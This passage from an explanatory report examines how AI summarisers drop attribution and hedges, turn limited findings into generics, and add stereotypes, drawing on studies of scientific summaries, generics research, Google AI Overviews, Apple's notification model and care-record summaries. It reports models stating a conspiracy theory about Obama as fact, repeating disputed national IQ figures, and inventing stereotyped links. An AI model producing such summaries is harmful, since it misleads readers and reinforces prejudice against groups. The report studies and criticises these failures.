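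CAMS guarantees citation. The sentence "Young people from Northtown do not want to work" would meet all its requirements if a marker after it led to Reed's words. The first step might even remove her name. It restores missing details such as times and places so that each claim can stand alone, but Guan does not list the speaker among them. The model that writes the summary receives only the claims, so it couldn't restore a dropped name. A reader who followed the marker might not find the hedge "in my experience" either, because the linked passages are usually shorter than a sentence and could begin after it.

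CAMS comes closer to attribution when articles contradict each other. It reported both sides of 61% of the conflicts in a test collection, compared with 18% for an ordinary language model, and credited each side to the right article with 73% accuracy. But these conflicts were over facts, such as whether 30 or 47 people had died, and CAMS credited the claims to articles instead of people. Guan also set it to report both sides every time, which could create false balance if one source is much weaker. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a memory system that similarly requires every stored claim to keep a link to its source passage, but this doesn't necessarily preserve who made the claim.

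A "SOURCE" field for each claim could fill the gap. Kwon points out that a simple program can check this field, for instance by rejecting a record if the field is empty but the original names a speaker. Neither Kwon nor Guan tested this combination in summaries for readers.

### From short notes to columns

The memory experiments probably exaggerate the pressure to cut doubt and attribution from a summary of an opinion column. Kwon's strongest results come from compressing eight notes into 25 words or fewer, while a summary of one column might run to 100 words. The experiments are closer to writing a headline or a phone notification. Ordinary rewriting tends to raise certainty even without a tight word limit, so that effect seems more likely to carry over to longer summaries.

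Columns also express doubt differently from Kwon's notes, which stated the source and the uncertainty beside each claim. A columnist's name usually appears once, above the article, and many of the judgements below it have no hedge. In a pilot with ten notes, a model filled in all of Kwon's labelled fields by itself and marked eight of the sources as rumour or hedged. But those notes were short remarks with obvious signs of doubt, and a confident columnist gives fewer such signs.

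The purpose of the text matters too. Kwon notes in *FACTWASH* that dropping "according to the AP" from a news summary may be right. The news agency's name often shows only where a routine fact came from, so most readers lose far less without it than without Reed's name. None of these experiments tested claims about social groups, so they can't show whether models treat a generic like hers differently from a claim about Alice's job.

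Attribution is easier to preserve in a summary of a column than in a memory system's notes. Most of the opinions in a column belong to one person, so the summary can begin with "Reed argues that" and make clear that the following sentences report her views. A memory system stores each statement separately, so every note needs its own attribution. Each sentence in a column summary also needs its own if another program might later copy it alone.

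## How summaries of research turn limited findings into general claims

A summary can credit a speaker and still turn a claim about a few people into a claim about everyone like them. Suppose Anna Reed's column also says, "Three of the young people I hired from Northtown last year left within a month." A summariser might write, "Reed reports that young people from Northtown don't stay in their jobs." This still credits Reed, but it is now about all the town's young people instead of three former employees. Reed made a general claim herself when she wrote that young people from Northtown don't want to work, but the summariser would have added this one.

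Nobody appears to have measured how often AI summaries present the opinions in columns as fact. The best evidence comes from summaries of scientific papers, which usually state who took part and what happened to them.

### Three ways to broaden a finding

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 100 full medical articles and 200 abstracts. Half of the abstracts came from medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in each original and each summary.

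| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| To a generic | Disinformation "had strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs" | It "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" |
| From past to present | Coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats | It "does not significantly increase" them |
| From description to advice | Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" | The diet "should be considered" |

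In the first example, the experiment showed how disinformation affected the participants, but ChatGPT's summary was about individuals in general. The most common change was the introduction of generics. When GPT-4 Turbo summarised the 200 abstracts, it introduced generics in 51 cases, changed the past tense to the present in 41 and added advice in 5.

Whether a summary attributed its claims did not affect how the study coded it. One DeepSeek summary began "The study concluded that" but still counted as broader than its source, because it said that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with less cancer where the original said "was associated". The study therefore measures whether summaries broaden claims, not whether they drop attribution, and a summary of Reed's column could do either without the other.

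### What the ten models did

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained one. The first prompt asked only for a summary, the second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The researchers gave some models only the first prompt.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
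|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |

The paper reports that the worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures come from counting the summaries that made general claims, 46 for DeepSeek and 93 for LLaMA 3.3, and subtracting the 20 original abstracts that already did. This slightly understates the problem, because only the other 80 abstracts could be broadened. DeepSeek broadened 29 of those 80 with the simple prompt, and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 73 when told to avoid inaccuracies.

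The results from the other journals are much less alarming. By subtraction, 88 of their 100 abstracts already contained a broad conclusion. Whatever the prompt, the four older models that summarised both sets produced between 81 and 95 summaries with one. These models therefore did most of their broadening in medicine, where leading journals prefer the past tense. Research on human behaviour is closer to claims about social groups, and in that research the scientists had usually generalised already. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models only on medical texts.

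They also compared summaries of the 100 full medical articles by three of the models, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, with experts' summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds that a model's summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the number of summaries with a broad conclusion divided by the number without one, so this does not mean the models produced five times as many broad summaries. If 30% of the experts' summaries had been broad, for instance, about 68% of the models' would have been.

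### Asking for accuracy

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them more likely to draw broad conclusions. Across the experiment, the instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (1.90 times, with an interval from 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt did not mention scope, so nothing in it indicated that changing "these participants did" to "people do" would be inaccurate.

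The memory experiments by Zhan and colleagues support the more mundane explanation, since errors fell sharply when the instruction specified what to keep. A comparable instruction for research summaries would tell the model to keep numbers, the past tense and the description of the participants. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers enforce the past tense, but they did not test this.

The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a "temperature" of zero than at 0.7. This setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and ordinary chatbot users usually can't change it.

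Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because none of its three versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did little better with the simple prompt than ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that overgeneralise. It doubled the number of broad conclusions from 20 to 40, one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5. ChatGPT-4.5's result (*p* = 0.047) was also not significant at the stricter threshold of 0.025 that they had set for this analysis. The evidence of careful summarising is stronger for Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

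The newer models, those available in March 2025, tended to do worse than older ones. The researchers suspect that training is responsible, since people who rate a model's answers may prefer confident, broad statements to cautious ones. The researchers did not test this explanation, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026.

### Is broad wording a mistake?

In the newsletter post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that summarizing research properly involves some broadening. Abstracts are unusually cautious, and scientists go much further in their discussion sections, where they explain what a result might mean. Readers expect some of this interpretation in a summary. The coding scheme can't distinguish an exaggeration from an inference that most scientists would accept.

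This is a fair criticism of the scheme. The change from "was associated" to "is associated" would mislead few people, and Peters and Chin-Yee agree that generics can be justified and make science easier to follow. They did not judge whether any conclusion was true. But the models also broadened conclusions when they summarised full articles, which include discussion sections. The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* wrote useful summaries of the same articles without broadening the conclusions, although they were writing for doctors, and a popular science writer might generalise more.

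Broadening a claim can also remove facts that a reader needs. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide found that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with type 2 diabetes and left out the 26-week period, which a doctor would want to know.

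Grawitch also tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same errors. He used only one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, and calls the test anecdotal. His result is a reason to repeat the study, but it doesn't show that the problem has gone.

The closest follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), tested how models rate generics rather than how they summarise research. It compared ratings of 18 research conclusions from 432 people with 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-5 rated the generics 1.05 points more credible than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.69 points more credible. Compared with laypeople, both models also rated the generics as applying to more people.

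The researchers then asked which wording would best report a typical finding. Among the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that" and 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, while DeepSeek mostly agreed with the humans. One of ChatGPT-5's explanations was that "overly attributing the claim to the study itself can dilute the message", though a model's explanation of its choice may not describe what produces its summaries.

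### From "these people did" to "people do"

"Three of the people Reed hired left within a month" is easy to check, and a reader can see that three is a small number. "Young people from Northtown don't stay in their jobs" gives no number to check and, like other generics, allows exceptions. In *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?*, Peters and Ojea Quintana (2024) add that a speaker can retreat to a weaker reading when challenged, such as "I only meant some of them". If a summary doesn't attribute the claim to anyone, the reader has no speaker to ask whether a weaker reading was meant.

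Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, estimated how often generics in ordinary writing mean no more than "some". They took real generics from web pages and Reddit, put "all", "most" or "some" in front of each, and used a language model to calculate how improbable the words after the verb became:

*H*(*q*) = −(1/*n*) × Σ log P(*tᵢ* | all earlier words, including *q*),

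where *q* is the added word and *t*₁ to *tₙ* are the tokens after the verb. The word with the lowest *H* fits best. For "tigers have stripes", the model compares how well "stripes" follows "all tigers have", "most tigers have" and "some tigers have". "Some" fitted best for nearly 20% of the generics. This is an estimate from word probabilities, and many of the published examples are about plants, animals and materials, so the share for social groups could be quite different.

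Readers tend to take a generic as covering far more than some members of a group. In a 2010 experiment by the psychologist Andrei Cimpian and colleagues, as Peters and Ojea Quintana describe it, people accepted generics on evidence about only some members of a group, yet took them to apply to all members. Suppose Reed accepts a generic once 60% of the young people she meets fit it, and her readers take it to mean 90%. The share they infer is 30 percentage points higher than the share she required, although nobody has lied. A summariser that writes a generic based on three employees starts from far weaker evidence.

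People accept general claims about dangerous or shocking traits on even less evidence, as with "Ticks carry Lyme disease". The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie calls such generics "striking" and argues that people generalise a danger from a few cases because they assume that the whole kind is disposed to it. Two stabbings might therefore be enough for readers to accept "Young people from Northtown carry knives", though they would probably want more evidence for a harmless trait, such as carrying umbrellas. This matters for summaries of opinion because columns about a social group are often about crime or some other threat.

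### The Zarpie experiments

Many psychologists think generics also change how people understand the group itself. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, describes the design of the best-known experiment, by Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek (2012). Adults and children aged three and four read a picture book about an invented people called Zarpies. Some read generics such as "Zarpies sleep in tall trees". Others saw the same pictures with "This Zarpie sleeps in a tall tree" or "This one sleeps in a tall tree".

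The researchers then tested for essentialism by asking, for example, whether a Zarpie child adopted by a mother from another group would grow up like its birth mother or its adoptive mother. Children and adults who had read the generics gave more essentialist answers, such as that the child would take after its birth mother. In a further study, the researchers led parents to hold an essentialist view of Zarpies, and the parents then used more than twice as many generics when talking to their children about Zarpies. Essentialist beliefs can therefore lead people to use more generics, which in turn spread those beliefs.

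Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025), in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, report that the effect in such experiments lasted at least several days. They attribute it to what listeners infer from the speaker's wording. A parent who says "Boys play baseball" could have said "This boy" or "Kids", so a child concludes that boys are a real and distinct kind of person. On this account, a sentence's form matters more than its content. Even children who heard that Zarpies have striped hair because they are *taught* to paint it became more essentialist than children who heard the same explanation about one Zarpie at a time.

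Rhodes and colleagues expect the effect mainly with simple nouns such as "boys" or "Muslims", not with long descriptions such as "hazel-eyed Brooklyn boys". "Young people from Northtown" is somewhere in between. If the researchers are right, a summariser that shortened this phrase to "Northtowners" could strengthen the effect, even though the change would seem only to save space.

### Do generics really essentialise?

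Other researchers dispute how strong this effect is and whether it is specific to generics. The philosopher Jennifer Saul pointed out that the early experiments compared generics only with sentences about individuals, so any sentence implying that a trait is common might have had the same effect. *Language Signaling High Proportions and Generics Lead to Generalizing, but Not Essentializing* (Hoicka, Saul and colleagues, 2021) tested this by adding sentences such as "Most Zarpies sleep in tall trees". Both generics and "most" sentences led children and adults to expect that a new Zarpie would sleep in a tall tree, but neither made them more likely to think that a Zarpie child raised elsewhere would do so.

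The effect of generics also seems to depend on the trait. According to Neufeld and colleagues, experiments on adults by Noyes and Keil in 2019 found that generics strongly encouraged the belief that members of an invented group have a lot in common, but only slightly encouraged the belief that something inside them makes them that way (essentialism). Generics about biological traits, as in "men grow beards", produced essentialism, but those about cultural traits did not reliably do so. In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development* (2020), Noyes and Keil tested 240 American children. Generics always led the children to think that a trait was no accident. Children aged four and five attributed it to upbringing, while those aged six to nine attributed it to nature or upbringing, depending on what the trait was.

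Rhodes and colleagues accept that adults pay attention to content, but argue that essentialism includes several beliefs, such as that a group has sharp boundaries or that its traits are inborn. They say a weak result on one of these beliefs does not settle the matter. Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions, since some of what Noyes and Keil count as seeing a group as a kind would count as essentialism to others.

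The dispute matters less for stereotypes than it might seem, because a stereotype doesn't require a theory of why a group's members have a trait. The participants in Hoicka and colleagues' experiment did not become more essentialist, but they expected the next Zarpie to behave like the others. An employer who expected the next applicant from Northtown to behave like the others would turn that applicant away for the same bad reason. The results also suggest that "most" is no safer than a generic, so a summariser that generalised from Reed's three employees to "most young people from Northtown" would not have avoided the problem.

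### When the speaker doesn't know the group

Stephenson, Moran and colleagues (2025) came close to testing what attribution does in *Speaker knowledge modulates the effects of generic language on essentialist beliefs*. In two studies, 448 children and 433 adults watched videos about Zarpies. Some heard a narrator who had lived in the Zarpies' town for a long time and spoke confidently. Others heard a narrator who had never been there and used hedges such as "I'm not sure if this is true". Each narrator used either generics or sentences about one Zarpie.

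Generics multiplied the odds that adults would give an essentialist answer by 2.2 in the first study and 3.0 in the second when the narrator was knowledgeable, but made no significant difference when the narrator was ignorant. Adults evidently discounted a generic when they could tell that the speaker did not know the group.

Children aged five to nine did this only in the second study, where they answered a question right after each statement. In the first study, the questions came at the end, and generics slightly increased the children's essentialism no matter who had spoken. The researchers suggest that the children remembered the claims but had forgotten about the speaker.

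This is the best available reason to think that losing attribution could strengthen a stereotype. A reader who learns that Reed has only driven through Northtown can discount her generic claim, as the adults did, but has no such clue if a summary states the claim as fact without naming her. By the same reasoning, if Reed had taught there for 20 years, naming her could make the claim more persuasive.

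The experiment does not show this directly. The ignorant narrator also hedged, so the hedges may have caused part of the effect. Every participant knew who was speaking, so we can't tell whether readers would treat a sentence with no speaker like one from a local expert or a stranger. The videos also contained eight statements in a row about a group that nobody had heard of, whereas a summary may contain one generic, and its readers may already have firm views about the group.

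No study appears to have shown people AI summaries of opinions about a social group and then measured whether they essentialised the group. Peters and Chin-Yee had models summarise scientific texts but did not examine what readers came to believe. The psychologists measured beliefs, but used sentences they had written themselves.

### Generics before the summary

Many generics about groups are already in the text that a summariser is given. Peters and Ojea Quintana trained a classifier to find them in about 1.1 million English-language tweets from 2022 that mentioned a political, gender or ethnic group. They found no generic in 78% of the tweets, although they had expected most to contain one. The tweets with generics received more likes and retweets. The classifier detected generics of any kind, whereas the GeniL dataset also distinguishes sentences that promote a generalisation from those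 that only mention one.

Generics about ethnic groups were more common than generics about political groups, which the researchers had not predicted. Negative tweets with generics were more common, and more widely retweeted, when they targeted political groups. These are correlations, so another feature of the tweets, such as anger, may explain why people shared them. But a program that summarises online discussion and favours popular posts would probably pick up a disproportionate number of generics. In the broadcasters' audit, ChatGPT's answer about East German voters drew on a Reddit discussion whose title was a generic about East Germany.

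### Countering a generic

If a source contains a generic about a group, a summariser or a moderator could add a reply. Allaway and colleagues compared five kinds, which they generated automatically for stereotypes that people had found in 227 social media posts. For "Scots are drunkards", the replies would take roughly these forms:

- Lots of people can be drunkards.
- Americans can also be drunkards.
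- These groups of Scots are not drunkards: babies, and so on.
- These individual Scots are not drunkards: Ewan McGregor, and so on.
- All groups of people deserve tolerance.

Crowd workers playing content moderators picked the two replies they thought best. They chose "lots of people" most often and the lists of exceptions least often. Workers who agreed with the stereotype favoured "lots of people" even more strongly. The lists contained many errors, such as naming Michael Jackson as an Ethiopian, but leaving out the faulty ones did not change the ranking. The experiment measured which replies people preferred, not whether any reply changed a belief.

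Countering a stereotype with another generic, such as "Young people from Northtown work hard", may backfire. In a study cited by Rhodes and colleagues, parents who used more generics about gender had children with more essentialist views of it, even when the generics contradicted stereotypes, as in "Girls play football". Children who hear such a sentence may mainly learn that girls are a distinct kind of person. This is a correlation in young children, so it is weak evidence about adults reading the news.

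A summariser can often avoid the problem by keeping the source's limits. "Three of the young people Reed hired from Northtown last year left within a month" is barely longer than the generic. A careful summary need not sound less convincing either. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues found that readers rated past-tense conclusions as less general than generics, by 0.36 points out of five, and very slightly more credible. However, psychologists responded to the past tense much more strongly than laypeople did, so general readers may need the number "three" as well as the past tense.

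## Stereotypes in search answers, phone notifications and care records

A summariser can repeat a stereotype from its source, as when it includes Anna Reed's sentence about young people from Northtown without her name. The model can also add a stereotype. Suppose Reed wrote that two men, one from Northtown and one from the next town, applied for a job and that one of them turned up late. If the model wrote that the man from Northtown was late, the summary would contain a prejudice that Reed never expressed. A model can also produce a stereotype by omitting facts. If Reed praised four of her Northtown employees and criticised a fifth, a summary that mentioned only the criticism could mislead even if every sentence were accurate.

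AI search answers, Apple's phone summaries and summaries of English care records provide real examples of these three routes.

### A president's religion

In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews across the United States. These are AI-written answers shown above its search results. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked Google how many Muslims had been US president. According to the Associated Press (2024), it answered, "The United States has had one Muslim president, Barack Hussein Obama." Obama is a Christian, and the claim that he is secretly a Muslim is an old conspiracy theory.

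The Overview cited a chapter in an academic book by historians. *Google takes down incorrect AI answer* (deHahn, 2024) gives the chapter's title as "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?" Mitchell said that the chapter referred to the theory without making the claim itself. The Overview also cited a Wikipedia page on presidents' religions, which mentioned the theory. It stated as fact a belief that these sources had discussed. The link to the chapter gave readers little protection, since someone who saw only the title might have taken it as support.

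Google removed the answer and said it had violated the company's policies. When deHahn's newspaper, The National, entered the same question without the question mark, the Overview correctly answered that the US had not had a Muslim president. A screenshot of one answer is therefore poor evidence of how often the error occurred.

In *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the launch, Google attributed most errors to misread queries, misread language on web pages and a shortage of good information. It had made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and users' posts, and had stopped showing Overviews for some queries where they had been unhelpful. Google also reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview had violated its content policies. But an answer can be wrong without violating those policies, and a count of unique queries doesn't show how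 many people saw each answer.

Google had made a similar mistake years before AI Overviews. In *What religion is Barack Obama?* (Oxford University Press, 2016), a historian describes asking Google that question. A box above the results answered "Muslim" in large type, followed by a line from Wikipedia that began by calling Obama a practising Christian. That box showed the evidence against its answer, whereas in 2024 the evidence was only in the cited pages.

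The claim also appeared in a 2009 opinion column in The Washington Times. The columnist recalled that an admirer had called Bill Clinton "America's first black president", and argued that by the same standard Obama would have to count as the first Muslim one. The newspaper's page now carries a correction stating that Obama is not a Muslim. There is no evidence that Google's answer drew on this column, but a summary of it could easily make the same error by leaving out the columnist's name and the comparison with Clinton, which would turn a remark about identity politics into a statement about Obama's religion.

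The theory behind the Obama answer is prejudiced because it presents Islam as something a president would need to hide, though being a Muslim is no discredit. The answer itself is about one man, so it isn't a stereotype. But a reader who believed it would have accepted the theory's main claim without learning who spread it or why.

### National IQ figures

The answers about national IQ are closer to a stereotype because they compare the intelligence of whole populations. Patrik Hermansson, a researcher at the anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, was investigating the revival of "race science", the discredited idea that humanity consists of biologically separate races that differ in traits such as intelligence. When he searched for the average IQs of nations, Google's Overviews gave figures derived from the work of the psychologist Richard Lynn. According to People of Color in Tech (2024), the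 magazine WIRED confirmed this in 2024 and found that Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot also referred to Lynn's work.

Lynn and Vanhanen published average IQ estimates for 185 nations in 2002 and found that they correlated with income per person, as Warne (2022) recounts. Critics say the estimates rest on poor samples and unsound methods. In Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a ‘public health warning?’* (2024), the editors of *Proceedings B* say they retracted a paper based on Lynn's data because of "manifest problems in the data" and the harm that could come from a dataset that seems to show people in some regions as below normal intelligence. Elsevier has also reviewed papers that used the dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database*.

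Warne opposes both accepting the scores without reservation and rejecting the whole dataset, and he suggests ways to compensate for its deficiencies. Even on this more favourable view, a search answer that gives one of the figures should include a warning.

Even an accurate average would not show that a country's people were naturally more or less intelligent than others. David Robert Grimes writes in *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’*, an opinion article in Scientific American, that Kenya's national IQ rose by 26.3 points between 1984 and 1998, which he attributes to better nutrition, health and parental literacy. A single national figure leaves out such changes, so a reader may mistake it for a fixed trait of the country's people, a way of thinking called essentialism.

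Like the White House's account of its tariffs, an IQ estimate is a factual claim that needs attribution because experts dispute it. A figure is also easy to separate from its source. A reader who is told that Lynn based the estimate on samples other researchers consider inadequate has reason to question it, but without that attribution the number looks like a census result.

Naming Lynn might not be enough to warn readers. Some of the answers may have named him, since Copilot and Perplexity referred to his work, but few readers would recognise the name, and "according to the psychologist Richard Lynn" could make the figure sound more authoritative. A useful answer would also mention that other researchers dispute the data and that a journal has retracted research based on it.

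Google told WIRED that it aimed to link to good pages but that few might exist for some searches. It referred Scientific American to the same statement, and Microsoft gave WIRED a similar explanation. A shortage of good pages may explain why the systems found Lynn's figures. But it is also a reason to give no answer, and Google had said after the Obama error that it was already withholding Overviews for some queries.

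### Search answers since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the IQ or Obama queries on 2026 products. The closest evidence comes from tests using conspiracy theories, a few of which concern ethnic groups.

In late 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues asked seven chatbots about nine such theories (*Just Asking Questions*, 2026). The chatbots generally answered with facts when asked about the false claim that Obama was born in Kenya and about the "Great Replacement", a supposed global replacement of white populations. They were most likely to express open disapproval of the Great Replacement and of a false rumour that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, though they pointed to reliable sources less often on these topics. When asked about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, they more often presented conspiracy theories as alternatives to the official account.

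FitzGerald and colleagues suspect that AI companies concentrate on preventing answers that look racist. They inferred this from the chatbots' answers, because the companies had not published clear rules. If so, a chatbot might challenge an openly racist theory but repeat a national IQ score, which looks like an ordinary statistic.

Search summaries seem to be less reliable. In *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) report on Overviews they collected over a week in January 2026. Some were about "chemtrails", the belief that the trails behind aircraft are part of a programme to change the weather or climate. Others were about "15-minute cities", a planning idea that conspiracy theorists see as a plot to control residents. The Overviews usually rejected the theories, though often in only a few words. But 12.5% of those about 15-minute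 cities created false balance by treating the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One described the control aspect as "where critics focus their backlash" without naming any critics, much like the grade C summary of Reed's sentence.

Overviews were also more likely to support the theory when the query contained words that a believer might use, such as "15 minute city segregation". A Google spokesperson said that Overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". This may also help explain the Obama answer, because a question about how many Muslim presidents there have been will match pages that discuss the conspiracy theory about him. Kasianenko and colleagues add that a Munich court recently found Google liable for false claims in its Overviews, although Google argued that it warns users about errors and that they can check the answers.

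NPR and NewsGuard's test, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), also gave more reason for caution about search summaries than about chatbots. Neither that test nor the one by Kasianenko and colleagues measured how search summaries treat disputed statistics about ethnic or national groups.

### Stereotypes that Apple's model added

Apple Intelligence, the AI software on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs, automatically summarises notifications, messages and emails. In December 2024 the BBC complained about a summary of its news falsely stating that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. According to AppleInsider, Apple turned off the summaries for news apps but kept them for communication apps such as Messages.

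The non-profit AI Forensics then tested Apple's on-device language model for social bias. Apple (2025) had given app developers direct access to the model, which allowed AI Forensics to test it with its own texts. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) gives the main results, and The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes the tests in more detail.

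| Test | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 200 invented news stories, each with a White, Black, Hispanic and Asian protagonist | Summaries mentioned ethnicity for 53% of White, 64% of Black, 86% of Hispanic and 89% of Asian protagonists |
| First names | 200 real BBC headlines | Summaries kept 80% of women's first names and 69% of men's |
| Pronouns | More than 70,000 invented scenarios, each with two professions and an unclear "he" or "she" | 77% of summaries tied the pronoun to one person, and 67% of those choices fitted a gender stereotype |
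| Other traits | 900 invented scenarios covering eight traits, including religion, disability and nationality | 15% of summaries invented a connection, and 72% of these fitted a stereotype |

The reported sample sizes look inconsistent because they count different things. The model summarised each version of each news story ten times, which gives

200 stories × 4 versions × 10 summaries = 8,000 summaries.

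The Decoder and AppleInsider both say the whole investigation produced more than 10,000 summaries. This is true but far too low, because the 8,000 ethnicity summaries and the 70,000 pronoun scenarios add up to about 78,000, even if the model summarised each scenario only once.

The pronoun test used ambiguous messages like this invented one: "The surgeon told the nurse that she was running late." Either person could be late, so an accurate summary has to leave the question open, and "Nurse is running late" would be a guess. Apple's model left about 23% of the scenarios open, resolved about 52% in line with a stereotype (0.77 × 0.67), and resolved about 25% in some other way. Random guesses should fit the stereotype about half the time, so the bias is the difference between that half and the 67% of guesses that AI Forensics found. AppleInsider describes the 67% as cases in which the model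 assumed a doctor was a man, but the figure covers stereotypes about all the professions in the test.

The Decoder reports that the model's choices closely matched the real share of women in each US profession. The model probably learned these patterns from text about real jobs. They may be statistically accurate, but they can't show which person in a particular message was late.

The test of other traits comes closest to showing the model adding a prejudice. One text mentioned two clients and a positive test result without making clear whose it was, and the model assigned the result to the client described as gay. Another said that one of two panellists didn't know the subject, and the model chose the one of short stature. Other summaries linked a Syrian student to terrorism and described a pregnant applicant as unfit for work. Someone who read such a summary on a locked phone couldn't tell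 from it that the model, rather than the sender, had made the connection.

AI Forensics ran the same scenarios on Google's Gemma3-1B, a model about a third the size of Apple's. Gemma invented a connection in 6% of cases, and 59% of these fitted a stereotype. Overall, about 11% of Apple's summaries and 3.5% of Google's contained an invented connection that fitted a stereotype, so a much smaller model can make fewer of these mistakes. If each model summarised each scenario once, Gemma's 59% is about 32 out of 54, which could occur by chance even if the model had no preference for stereotypes.

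The ethnicity test differs in that the model only selected information. Each story stated the protagonist's ethnicity, and the model either kept it or left it out. The test measured only how often the summaries mentioned ethnicity, so it doesn't show that the model assumes people are white, as AppleInsider concludes. Uneven mentions could still promote a stereotype. If a phone summarised 100 crime stories about White suspects and 100 about Asian ones at these rates, its owner would see the word "White" 53 times and "Asian" 89 times, although the originals mentioned ethnicity equally often.

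The difference in the use of first names may have the same cause, and The Decoder notes that research links using a surname alone to higher status. But the headlines were real, and if the women in them were less famous than the men, readers may have needed their first names to identify them.

### Are the Apple tests realistic?

AppleInsider considers the deliberately ambiguous pronouns the biggest flaw in the research. People do not usually write to each other in sentences designed to hide who did what. AI Forensics acknowledges that its scenarios are "synthetic constructions designed to probe specific bias dimensions, not naturalistic notifications", and that real messages may be worded differently.

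The objection is right that a 77% error rate on ambiguous pronouns does not mean the model misreads 77% of messages containing a pronoun, because the meaning is probably clear in most messages. The recipient may also know the people involved and notice the mistake. AI Forensics did not measure how often ambiguous messages occur, so nobody can calculate from these results how many false summaries reach users.

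But ambiguity was necessary to reveal the bias, because an accurate model doesn't have to guess when a message has only one possible reading. The objection also doesn't apply to the ethnicity test, in which every story was explicit. Hundreds of millions of devices use Apple Intelligence, so even a rare error could affect many people.

AI Forensics also tested the model through Apple's developer tools. AppleInsider thinks this test closely matches what users of other companies' messaging apps might see. Apple's own notification summaries could behave differently if Apple gives the model other instructions. Apple does not appear to have replied publicly to the report.

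### What care summaries left out

Social workers write long notes about the people they support, and some English local authorities now use language models to summarise these notes. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether a summary changes when the same person is described as a man instead of a woman. Rickman started with the records of 3,046 older people in one London authority, written between 2010 and 2020, and excluded very short and very long descriptions and any that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

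Meta's Llama 3 model then rewrote each remaining text with the opposite gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". A program checked that the two versions had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each, apart from gendered words. This left 617 pairs.

The comparison uses a definition of fairness called *counterfactual fairness*. A system is fair to a person if its output would be equally likely had the person's gender been different and everything else the same:

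P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a*′) = *y* | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*) for every possible output *y*.

Here *A* is the person's gender, *X* is the rest of the record, *Ŷ*(*a*) is the output for the actual gender and *Ŷ*(*a*′) is the output for the changed gender. Two summaries of the same text rarely match word for word, so Rickman compared their tone and how often they mentioned certain themes and used individual words.

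Four models summarised both versions of each text at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. Two, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, dated from 2019, and the other two, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, from 2024. Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure, and Gemma showed the most.

| Word or theme in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
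| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

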